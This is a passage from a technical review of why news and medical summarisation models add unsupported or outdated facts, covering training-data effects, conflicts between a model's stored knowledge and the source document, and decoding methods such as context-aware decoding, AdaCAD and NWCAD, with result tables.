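The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where its derivative, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.67. A model that names a place only 1% of the time has a loss of 2.77, and one that never does has an infinite loss.

All of this holds even if the model cannot identify the correct place. Suppose the article's clues leave five equally likely towns. The loss is then lowest if the model gives each town a 20% chance whenever it names one. If it samples its summaries from these probabilities, 12% name the right town (0.6 × 0.2), 48% name a wrong one (0.6 × 0.8) and 40% name none. By the earlier calculation of harm and benefit, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth making only if a false addition does less than a quarter as much harm as a true one does good. Log loss does not include that harm. It depends only on the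 probability the model gives to the journalist's words, so it penalises naming the wrong town no more than leaving the town out.

Writing one word at a time can make the guessing worse. For example, a summary might have a 40% chance of ending without a place and a 60% chance of continuing with "in" and one of five equally likely towns. A model that always picks the likeliest next word will always pick "in". It then has to name a town, and is wrong in 80% of summaries. A program that compares complete sentences could avoid this, because the sentence with no place has a probability of 40% and each sentence with a town has only 12%.

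If this account is right, fine-tuned models should add unsupported facts about as often as their training summaries do. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, provide figures that can test this. They used software to find names, dates and numbers missing from the source, both in human-written references and in BART's output after fine-tuning on each dataset. Cochrane contains plain-language summaries of medical reviews, while MedEasi and ASSET contain simplified sentences.

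| Dataset | References with an unsupported item | BART outputs with an unsupported item |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 83% | 77% |
| MedEasi | 80% | 36% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74% | 68% |
| Cochrane | 68% | 69% |
| ASSET | 14% | 17% |

The two rates differ by no more than about six percentage points on every dataset except MedEasi, which has the fewest training examples. The software counts some rewordings as unsupported, and the figures for references come from only 100 examples per dataset, but the pattern fits the prediction well.

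Cochrane also provides a real example of training that teaches models to guess. Many of its references include a sentence such as "The evidence is current to September 2015", but the date is not in the model's input. The fine-tuned models learned to include a date without any way to determine the right one. For one review of a treatment during pregnancy, one model dated the evidence to February 2019 and another to September 2016. A third gave both March and May 2017 in the same summary.

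Removing unsupported content from the training references can reduce it in a model's summaries. When Flores and Cohan deleted sentences with unsupported items from the CNN/DailyMail references, the share of BART outputs containing such an item fell from 68% to 32%, although they kept over 99% of the training examples. The same cleaning of XSum lowered the share only from 77% to 70%, probably in part because they started from a version of BART already trained on the uncleaned XSum.

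The order in which a model learns also suggests that fine-tuning contributes to factual errors. For *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved copies of BART and PEGASUS at ten stages of fine-tuning. At first the models mostly copied from the article. On XSum, BART rewrote about as freely as the journalists after only 10% of the training, but an automatic classifier found more and more factual errors in its summaries after that. In one example, the article is about a suspect package at the office of a politician from Northern Ireland's Alliance Party. BART quickly learned to predict "package", which is in the article, but learned "Party", which is only in the reference summary, later and with less confidence. Over the same period BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7, so a developer watching only that score would have kept training.

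### Whether familiar subjects attract more additions

XSum's references probably have less influence on large language models that users prompt without fine-tuning. Such models may instead add more outside information on subjects that their training data covers more heavily. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, examined this with GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions on many tasks, including summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They chose 50 documents from each of three fields, news, medicine and law, and asked the models simply to summarise them. Linguists checked the news summaries, doctors checked the medical ones, and lawyers checked the legal ones, which summarised bills before the US Congress.

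| | News | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per summary | 3.43 | 3.59 | 4.01 |
| Sentences inconsistent with the source | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Share inconsistent | 13% | 11% | 4% |

Summaries of news, the most familiar of the three subjects, had the most errors. They also had more extrinsic errors, whereas errors in law and medicine more often came from misunderstanding the source. In one news summary, a model called the author of a prize-winning book about autism "Jeffrey Silberman". His first name was Steve, and the article as quoted gives only his surname.

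To estimate how much the models had read about each document, the researchers gave them only its title and asked for an overview. They measured how much of the original each overview reproduced, and overviews of news stories reproduced the most. A search of C4, the web text that Google used to pretrain T5, also found more pages about the news stories than about the other documents.

Ramprasad and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Its main weakness is that three subjects are too few to establish a correlation. The overview test also favours short documents, because an overview of a given length can reproduce a larger share of them, and the news articles were only a third as long as the others. The models copied more from the medical articles, which left less room for additions. The annotators differed too, and a doctor may overlook a true medical addition because it is familiar. Flan-T5-XL's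 training on XSum and CNN/DailyMail could explain some of its additions to news.

In contrast, *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of errors by many language models, found that smaller models, which store fewer facts, made most of the extrinsic errors in its sample of summaries. One model with 7 billion weights made 11 of the 17. The sample is tiny, but it does not suggest that knowing more leads a model to add more unsupported information. The study also found that models often state something false even when the correct fact is in their pretraining data.

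Researchers could settle the matter by controlling a model's pretraining data, as they have begun to do for other tasks. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows in controlled experiments that the mix of pretraining data determines how a model learns to compare entities. For *LECAT* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on simple stories mixed with statements about invented categories, such as that "valins" are poor. A similar experiment on summaries, which nobody seems to have tried yet, could teach a model the first names of invented politicians during pretraining and then fine-tune it on references that never mention them. If those names appeared in its summaries, they could only have come from pretraining.

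## Experiments in which stored knowledge contradicts the document

In 2015 CNN reported that Vice President Joe Biden would visit Iowa. PEGASUS, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, called him "Vice President Joe Biden" in its summary. Both the article and the model's weights contained that title, so it could have come from either. In 2021 CNN reported that President Joe Biden had signed executive orders on the coronavirus, and PEGASUS wrote, "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders to speed up vaccine distribution." The article called him President, so "Vice President" must have come from the weights.

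*Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses these two summaries to explain why articles that contradict stored knowledge make a sharper test than ordinary ones. When the document and stored knowledge agree, a model will write the same words whether it reads the document or ignores it, so its summary shows which source it used only when the two disagree.

Conflicts can also help to settle whether models that freely add facts override their documents more often, a question left open in the debate about true additions.

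### Politicians who changed office after 2019

Cheang and colleagues built the TempoSum benchmark from news about politicians. They assumed that models like PEGASUS had no knowledge of events after 2019, and searched Wikidata for political offices that had changed hands since then. They collected BBC and CNN articles that mentioned both an office and its holder, with at least one of the two in the reference summary. The benchmark has 2,260 BBC articles and 3,250 CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 and, for comparison, 6,254 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 and 970 CNN articles from 2012 to 2015.

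The researchers compared PEGASUS with a Transformer that had no pretraining. The models for BBC articles learned to summarise from XSum, and those for CNN articles from CNN/DailyMail. Two annotators from the research team read each summary of 150 articles per set and used Wikipedia to sort unsupported content into three kinds:

- **Outdated** content was true at some time before the article appeared, but no longer. "Vice President Joe Biden" in 2021 is an example.
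- **Non-verifiable** content has no support from any period. This label also covers sentences that make no sense.
- **Factual** content was true when the article appeared. This is a true addition.

An outdated title usually contradicts the document, so in the terms used so far it is an intrinsic hallucination.

The results for the later articles are below. The summary counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages, which fit totals of 108 for the BBC and 127 for CNN. Those totals match the share of the 150 articles on which the two annotators agreed (72% and 85%), so the researchers apparently left out the rest.

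| Summaries of later articles | PEGASUS | Transformer without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, outdated | 39.81% (43) | 33.33% (36) |
| BBC, non-verifiable | 24.07% (26) | 67.59% (73) |
| CNN, outdated | 3.94% (5) | 4.72% (6) |
| CNN, non-verifiable | 4.72% (6) | 26.77% (34) |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that pretraining encourages outdated statements. With pretraining, seven more summaries were outdated on the BBC articles, and one fewer on CNN. Treating the two BBC samples as independent gives a 95% range from about 6 points fewer outdated summaries with pretraining to 19 points more. The Transformer without pretraining also had fewer chances to be outdated, because so many of its sentences were nonsense. The fall in non-verifiable content with pretraining is far more certain, at 47 summaries out of 108. On these articles, pretraining made summaries much more reliable overall and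 at worst somewhat more outdated.

The Transformer had no pretraining, so it must have learned the old facts in its 36 outdated summaries from XSum, whose articles end in 2017. PEGASUS may have done the same. In one BBC article from 2020, the prime minister speaks in the House of Commons about the coronavirus lockdown, and a later sentence names Boris Johnson. PEGASUS began its summary with "Prime Minister David Cameron". Cheang and colleagues attribute the error to XSum, where Cameron's name often appears next to the title. The dates support this explanation, because Cameron left office in 2016 and Theresa May followed him. A model repeating the latest news in its pretraining data would more likely have named May or Johnson.

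Fine-tuning also seems to explain why the CNN rates are so much lower. Both versions of PEGASUS had the same pretraining, yet the one fine-tuned on XSum produced outdated information ten times as often as the one fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. XSum's references contain many outside facts, which probably taught the model to rely less on the document. The articles may also contribute, because if the BBC articles lack their opening sentences, as in XSum, the model has to connect the title with the name by itself.

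On this evidence, adding facts and overriding documents go together, at least in fine-tuned summarisers. XSum models add far more unsupported facts than CNN/DailyMail models and contradict their documents far more often.

TempoSum infers conflicts from dates, so some of its later articles may not contain any. For example, a 2020 article about President Trump would meet the selection rules because his office changed hands in 2021, but it would agree with what a model could have learned by 2019. The rate of outdated statements when there is a conflict may therefore be higher than 39.81%.

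### Two training methods that were meant to help

The researchers also tested PEGASUS with two methods for making summaries more faithful. CLIFF, by Cao and Wang, trains a model to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. ENT, by Xiao and Carenini, makes the model more likely to copy names from the document.

| Summaries of later articles | PEGASUS | PEGASUS with CLIFF | PEGASUS with ENT |
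|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, any hallucination | 61.1% | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| BBC, outdated | 39.8% | 25.0% | 44.4% |
| CNN, any hallucination | 10.2% | 18.1% | 40.9% |
| CNN, outdated | 3.9% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

On BBC articles CLIFF prevented 16 of the 43 outdated summaries, and in the lockdown example it correctly wrote "Prime Minister Boris Johnson". On CNN articles it did slightly worse than plain PEGASUS, producing three more outdated summaries.

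ENT did not help on either set, and on CNN it quadrupled the hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues suspect that the copying fails because it covers only names that software can recognise, not phrases such as "the prime minister". ENT's failure on BBC articles is also surprising because they had trained it on a cleaned version of XSum, without the references that name someone or something missing from the article. Fine-tuning on cleaner references was therefore not enough to stop outdated statements. The remaining examples presumably still paired Cameron with his title hundreds of times, in articles as well as references.

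### Names that suggest another nationality

TempoSum relied on politicians changing jobs, whereas Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, created conflicts by editing text. In the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, they replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and left everything else unchanged, including the stated nationality. For example, a paragraph about the French sprinter Antoine Richard became one about Naoki Tsukahara, "a former athlete from France" who had been French champion five times. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote that Tsukahara was "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

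The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name, using 400 edited paragraphs for each pair of countries. Separately, they had the pretrained models fill in the country in "[Name] is a citizen of [MASK]", given only the name.

| Origin of the new name | BART summaries with the wrong nationality | PEGASUS summaries with the wrong nationality | BART's accuracy from the name alone | PEGASUS's accuracy from the name alone |
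|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% | 15.7% |

Tsukahara is a real athlete, so BART might have remembered him in particular. To check, Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names that did not come from Wikipedia. The pattern was similar. BART gave the wrong nationality in 26% of summaries for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French names. It was mostly inferring nationality from the sound or spelling of a name. This is closer to GPT-4's guess that Johnny was Greg and Betsy's son than to remembering Juncker's first name, except that here the document gave the right answer.

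Pretraining seems to determine which names mislead a model, and fine-tuning how often they do so. Across the 15 countries, the names whose nationality a pretrained model could guess most accurately also caused the most errors in summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both models. Fine-tuning BART on CNN/DailyMail or on *New York Times* articles instead of XSum made errors much rarer, but the correlation was even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. Training only a small set of added weights on XSum also reduced BART's overall error rate, from 12.9% to 6.7%.

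PEGASUS made fewer errors, perhaps because it copied more. It copied about eight words at a time from the paragraph, compared with two for BART. A model that copies the whole phrase "a former athlete from France" does not replace "France" with "Japan". But PEGASUS also had weaker associations between names and countries, so copying may not fully explain the difference.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, ran the same name test on their own fine-tuned models. BART gave the wrong nationality in 5.61% of summaries, less than half the rate that Ladhak and colleagues found. Both versions were trained on XSum, so the exact rate evidently depends on details of training and generation. The pattern by region was the same, with errors in 13.41% of summaries for Asian names and under 1% for American and African names.

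AdvSumm trains a model to produce the reference summary while disturbing the model's internal representation of the document. It cut BART's error rate to 1.76%, but BART's ROUGE-1 score on XSum fell from 43.45 to 40.02. Without AdvSumm, Flan-T5 made errors in only 0.76% of summaries. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its training on many kinds of instruction, but they did not measure how strongly Flan-T5 associates names with countries, and it may have had weaker associations to begin with.

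*Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* extends tests of this kind to names in any subject area, again with fine-tuned summarisers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested large language models with multiple-choice questions about who had done what in short scenes. The scenes either matched a stereotype, such as boys being better than girls at maths, or reversed it. Changing only the people's social attributes significantly changed how often seven models misread the scenes.

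### Altered news and prompted summarisers

The closest thing to a conflict test of prompted summarisers is a study of gender bias, *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023). Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles, replacing people's first names, pronouns and titles but keeping their surnames. A story about Mikhail Gorbachev could become one about a Gorbachev with a common American first name, male or female. They had BART, PEGASUS and three sizes of Llama-2, an open chat model from Meta, summarise these versions.

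The models sometimes wrote the original name even though the document had replaced it. They also added first names where an article gave only a surname, and named other public figures of the period. Steen and Markert checked Llama-2's output by hand and found that these three behaviours accounted for most of its unsupported names. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, produced "Mikhail Gorbachev" 27 times, "Erich Honecker" 22 times and "Richard Nixon" 21 times.

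These numbers are small for 13,660 summaries. The largest Llama-2 produced about 2 unsupported names per 100 summaries, counting all those whose gender the researchers could identify. BART produced about 12 per 100 when fine-tuned on XSum and 2 per 100 when fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, which again suggests that XSum is a major cause of unsupported names. Llama-2 probably overrode the document fewer than 2 times per 100 summaries, since some of the names filled gaps without contradicting anything.

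Stored knowledge can also be more recent than the document. The names Gorbachev and Honecker suggest that many of these articles date from around 1989, when George H. W. Bush was president. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote "George H. W. Bush" 25 times and "George W. Bush", his son's name, 315 times.

### What decides whether memory or the document wins

Most other research on conflicts uses question answering, where short answers are easy to score, and its findings vary. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites some work in which models rely too heavily on stored knowledge and other work in which they handle contradictory evidence inconsistently.

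Part of the difficulty is that the model's answer, which the document contradicts, can be anything from firm knowledge to a wild guess. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) had three open models answer questions without the relevant documents and kept the cases where the answer conflicted with the document. These made up 78% to 82% of the questions in NewsQA, which covers news stories, and 15% to 33% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA. A model that has never read a particular news story can only guess its details, and a document overrides a guess more easily than a well-known fact.

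Three recent studies used newer or more varied models, but none included summarisation. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models on the same conflicts in several kinds of task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five recent models with different instructions. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) used 31 open models to repeat an older experiment on false capital cities.

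| | Tasks | False or conflicting information | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Five kinds of question answering, from copying out a sentence to combining a passage with memory | A real passage supporting a different answer, or an absurd rewrite | GPT-5.2 and five open models |
| Jeripity Venkata | 450 short factual questions, such as who directed a film | One confident sentence with the wrong name, mostly plausible | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 |
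| Fouilhé and colleagues | Questions about capitals and five other types of fact | One false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", or a fluent passage elaborating it | 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights |

The instructions in the prompt had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When instructed to answer only from the document, all five models gave the document's false answer essentially every time. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge, with the same document still visible, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

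Models are also more likely to follow the document over their stored knowledge when they can copy from it. In Sun and colleagues' simplest task, the model had to copy a sentence that answered the question, and conflicts made little difference. In another task, the model had to answer from the passage alone, but the answer might not appear there word for word. All six models did worse on this task when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its stored knowledge.

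This seems to contradict the near-perfect adherence to the document that Jeripity Venkata found, but the tasks differ. In his experiment the document was a single sentence containing the required name, so the model could copy it. Sun and colleagues required an explanation followed by a choice among four answers, which gives a model more opportunity to use its stored knowledge.

A subject's familiarity matters most once a model has stated its own answer. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. When only a false sentence came before the question, Claude accepted the false sentence for 99% to 100% of the questions at every level of popularity. When Claude had answered the question earlier in the conversation, it accepted the contradiction for 95% of the least popular subjects but only 72% of the most popular ones. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically, while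 Gemini accepted about 95% even for the most popular subjects.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, only 17 of the 31 models clearly relied more on memory for countries that are mentioned more often. The largest, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern, perhaps because a model trained on so much text has learned the capitals of obscure countries as well as those of familiar ones.

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between model size and how often they did so. This is partly because small models often had not memorised an answer that could conflict with the document. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test. Further training after pretraining did not have a consistent effect. It made the Ministral-3 Instruct family give the memorised capital 41 percentage points more often, but made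 Qwen3 give it 10 points less often.

These results partly conflict with the FACTS leaderboard, where models that answered more questions from memory were no less faithful to their documents. But the FACTS models are far more capable, and they are explicitly instructed to use the document.

Models find false information harder to ignore when it is plausible. In one task from Sun and colleagues, models had to answer from memory despite a misleading passage. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored knowledge and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. When the contradicting passage was absurd, such as one attributing the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party, it scored 71.8%. Coherent detail also makes models more likely to give the document's answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the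 probability of that answer rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, repeating a passage several times also increased its influence.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than any other factor. Changing only the form of the question, for instance to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. How often a model overrides documents with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often it will do so with other prompts, and an even poorer guide to other tasks.

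### How far the results apply to summaries

Most of these factors should lead a current model to follow the document rather than its stored knowledge when it summarises a news article. The request is about the article, which is usually long, coherent and plausible, and often repeats the important facts. This fits the low rate of unsupported names from Llama-2, and suggests that outdated titles are now much rarer than the 39.81% that PEGASUS produced on BBC articles.

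The percentages don't carry over to summaries, at least partly because a question about Biden's office directs the model to the sentence that contains it, while nothing prompts the model to check the office when it mentions it in passing in a summary of his vaccine policy. The office is also a small part of a sentence that the model writes in its own words, as in the task where GPT-5.2 lost 31 points. Copying protects a summary as it does an answer, which is consistent with the low rates for CNN/DailyMail models.

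Long articles can also contain both the old and new facts. For example, an article about a new prime minister will often name the previous one. According to Sun and colleagues, the 2024 study with real documents found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text.

A model used as a judge can make the same mistake. Sun and colleagues asked a model whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and supplied a passage that said yes but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The model repeated the passage, and its response matched the required answer, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the humans. A judge like this might also mark a summary wrong for faithfully reporting an article's mistake, which closed-domain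 faithfulness requires.

### Outdated titles in products

Documented cases of deployed summarisers giving politicians old titles are hard to find. The nearest is a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Feedback on Recurring Error in AI Response*, in which a user reports that ChatGPT called Donald Trump a "former U.S. President" at least four times after his second inauguration in January 2025. This happened in conversation and the complaint mentions no source document, so it is an example of outdated stored knowledge but not of a model overriding a source.

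Well-known failures of news summarisers involve other kinds of error. Apple withdrew its summaries of news notifications after several were false (Straight Arrow News, *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*). One stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Another named the winner of a darts championship before it began. The Washington Times (2025) found that Bloomberg had removed AI summaries from at least 20 articles. One of these summaries had not attributed a claim about when tariffs would start.

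The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. One wrong word in a politician's title is less newsworthy than a false report of a shooting, and a reader who knows the politician's current job may not bother to report the error. Testing newer models on an updated version of TempoSum would provide better evidence. Cheang and colleagues point out that the test articles must date from after a model's training data ends. Politicians have continued to change jobs, so newer articles should provide suitable test cases.

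## Experiments that strengthen or weaken a model's use of stored knowledge

Another way to study how stored knowledge affects a summary is to weaken or strengthen its influence within a single model and see what changes. Ideally, the adjusted model would stop writing "Vice President Joe Biden" in 2021 but still write "Jean-Claude Juncker". Most researchers who make such adjustments are interested in the first result, and few have checked for the second.

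### Subtracting what the model would write anyway

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from a score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which adjusts these scores without retraining the model. For each word, the model runs twice. The first run has the document, the request for a summary and the summary so far. The second has everything except the document, so its predictions can come only from stored knowledge and from words already in the summary. The adjusted score of a word is

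(1 + α) × (score with the document) − α × (score without the document).

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries. In terms of probabilities, the adjusted probability of a word w is proportional to

p_with(w) × [p_with(w) ÷ p_without(w)]^α,

which favours words that the document makes more likely.

Two invented cases show how this works when α = 0.5. In the first, a model is summarising the 2021 article about President Biden's executive orders. In the second, the model has already generated a mention of the European Commission and is about to generate Juncker's name.

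| Possible next word | Score with the document | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| Vice President | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Mr | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.25 |
| Jean-Claude | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.10 |

With ordinary decoding, the model would write the outdated "Vice President". The adjustment gives "President" the higher score, 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.45. But it also puts "Mr" ahead of "Jean-Claude", so the summary loses a correct first name that the document doesn't give. The formula penalises a stored fact whether it contradicts the document or fills a gap in it.

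A weaker adjustment, with α between about 0.11 and 0.38, would get both right. "President" overtakes "Vice President" above the lower value, and "Mr" overtakes "Jean-Claude" only above the higher one. With other scores, the first threshold could be higher than the second, and then no single α would get both right.

Some additions may even become more likely. At the very start of a summary, Juncker's name would score low in the second run, because without the document nothing points to him. The same applies to Xu and Durrett's example, in which the word "minister" in the article made "Cameron" far more likely after "David". Context-aware decoding would raise that probability further, even for an article written after Cameron left office. The method therefore weakens only the stored knowledge that a model would use without the document, so an addition that the document prompts can survive,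 whether it is true or false.

### Results on news summaries

Shi and colleagues tested eight models, with 3 to 30 billion weights, on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. They measured consistency with the article using FactKB, an automatic classifier. These are the averages for the eight models:

| | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | 23.9 | 28.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, FactKB | 80.7 | 87.7 |
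| XSum, ROUGE-L | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| XSum, FactKB | 43.1 | 56.2 |

Every model improved on both datasets, but reduced reliance on stored knowledge is probably not the only reason. For summaries, Shi and colleagues had the models pick each word at random according to its probability, leaving out only the least likely words. Multiplying all the scores by 1.5 makes the most likely words even more likely, so the model picks fewer odd words even without the subtraction.

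In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by always choosing the highest-scoring word, which they found works better than random sampling on CNN/DailyMail. Their results imply that context-aware decoding still helped, but only by about 2 points on AlignScore, another automatic measure of consistency with the source.

Results across model sizes also suggest that stored facts were not the main problem. Shi and colleagues tested seven sizes of Meta's OPT model, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. When the input contradicted what the model had memorised, the adjustment helped larger models more, as one would expect if they rely more on memory. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, it helped about equally at every size.

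Flan-T5 improved least on XSum. Context-aware decoding raised the FactKB scores of its two versions by only 4 or 5 points, from about 30 and 32, which were the lowest of any model. Its training included XSum summaries, so it may have learned to add outside facts in response to particular kinds of article. The second run would not predict such facts, so the subtraction would leave them in.

One XSum example is about the death of an Irish actor named only as "Lally" in the article excerpt. Ordinary decoding produced the name "Pat Lally" and the age 82, but the actor was Mick Lally, who was 64. Context-aware decoding removed both errors by producing "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel", with no first name or age. The example does not show whether it would have kept the first name if ordinary decoding had correctly produced "Mick".

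Neither study counted true additions. The higher ROUGE scores on XSum weakly suggest that some remained, since the reference summaries contain so many, but the extra matching words may not have come from true additions. A direct test would apply the method to a model whose additions people have already labelled, as in XEnt, and count how many true and false ones it removes. The studies also didn't use TempoSum, which would show how often the method corrects an outdated title.

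### Choosing the strength for each word

A fixed α can sharply reduce accuracy when the document and stored knowledge agree. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, tested context-aware decoding on questions with an accompanying passage. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 47.2% to 56.0% on NQ-Swap, a dataset in which researchers replaced the true answer in each passage with a different one, but lowered it from 88.6% to 55.8% on ordinary trivia questions.

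This happens because a correct answer already stored in the model scores highly in both runs. Suppose it scores 5.0 in each, while an irrelevant word scores 1.0 with the passage and −8.0 without it. With α = 0.5, the correct answer stays at 5.0 and the irrelevant word rises to 5.5. To solve this, Zhou and colleagues predict from the model's attention patterns whether there is a conflict, and adjust the scores only if there is. This restored accuracy on the trivia questions to 88.0%, but they did not test it on summaries.

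AdaCAD, by Wang and colleagues, sets α separately for each word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' predictions. This divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. For summaries, AdaCAD keeps α at 0.3 or higher because the first words are often so generic that the two runs barely differ.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaCAD on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and TofuEval, a set of topic-focused conversation summaries. AdaCAD's AlignScore was on average 4.16 points higher than ordinary decoding's and 2.19 points higher than that of context-aware decoding with a fixed α. The larger gain in the paper's abstract, 6.19, is the average advantage over four other methods. Two of those also adapt to the degree of conflict but scored about 4 and 6 points below ordinary decoding, so adapting the strength does not guarantee better summaries.

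*SARA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a third run, in which the model sees only the document's most important sentences. A small network, rewarded for a combination of ROUGE and FactKB scores, learns how much weight to give each run at each word. Across four models and three datasets (CNN/DailyMail, *New York Times* articles and how-to guides), the average FactKB score was 76.1 with ordinary decoding, 82.7 with context-aware decoding and 83.6 with SARA. Context-aware decoding therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement. SARA was also rewarded for the measure on which it had this small lead, although in one test it kept about two thirds of the lead when the researchers removed FactKB from the reward.

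The same study shows how the older method's results depend on α. These scores are for GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, on CNN/DailyMail:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 29.5 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 33.7 | 32.3 |
| FactKB | 70.5 | 76.4 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

Subtracting more made the summaries more consistent only up to a point, and at α = 1 most of the gain had disappeared. An α of 0.3 already gave 90% of the best improvement in FactKB, and in the invented example it corrects Biden's title and keeps Juncker's first name. A weak adjustment might therefore be a good compromise, though Liu and colleagues did not count additions either.

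Models trained to follow instructions gained less from context-aware decoding. On CNN/DailyMail, the method raised GPT-Neo's FactKB score by 13 points but those of Llama-2-Chat and Mistral-Instruct by only about 2, because both already scored above 90. Current models would probably gain even less on ordinary news.

A method from 2026 mostly chooses between the two runs instead of subtracting one from the other. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, wanted to stop irrelevant passages from changing answers that a model would otherwise get right. For each word, their method, NWCAD, follows these rules:

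1. If the two runs largely agree and the run without the document is confident, use the scores without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the run with the document clearly prefers one word, use the scores with the document.
3. If neither applies, use a form of context-aware decoding.

In question answering, only 1% to 2% of words reached the third rule. The method's success therefore came mainly from choosing the right run.

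The invented cases show how the methods differ. The table treats the two words in each case as the only possible ones so that the divergence can be calculated. The divergence is about 0.10 for Biden's title and 0.05 for Juncker's name.

| Method | Biden's title | Juncker's name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | Vice President | Jean-Claude |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | President | Mr |
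| AdaCAD, with α at its minimum of 0.3 | President | Jean-Claude |
| NWCAD, by its first rule | Vice President | Jean-Claude |

AdaCAD succeeds in both cases only because its minimum happens to fall between 0.11 and 0.38. NWCAD keeps the true addition but also the outdated title. NWCAD's first rule makes sense when a passage may be irrelevant, as search results often are, but a document that a user wants summarised is always relevant.

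On real summaries, NWCAD did well. Tao and Agrawal used AlignScore to compare the methods on TofuEval:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 40.4 | 37.7 | 23.8 |
| Ordinary decoding | 74.8 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 77.4 | 81.0 | 64.6 |
| AdaCAD | 75.8 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| NWCAD | 77.4 | 83.1 | 71.0 |

NWCAD scored 2 to 4 points higher on AlignScore than ordinary decoding for all three models, while context-aware decoding made Ministral's summaries worse. But AlignScore is a lenient measure. In the first row, the Llama models scored around 40 for "summaries" of conversations they had not seen, so a 2-point difference may not mean much to a reader.

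All these methods need a model's scores for individual words with and without the document. Tao and Agrawal could not apply theirs to GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not release those scores, so only a model's developer, or someone running an open model, can use these methods.

### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

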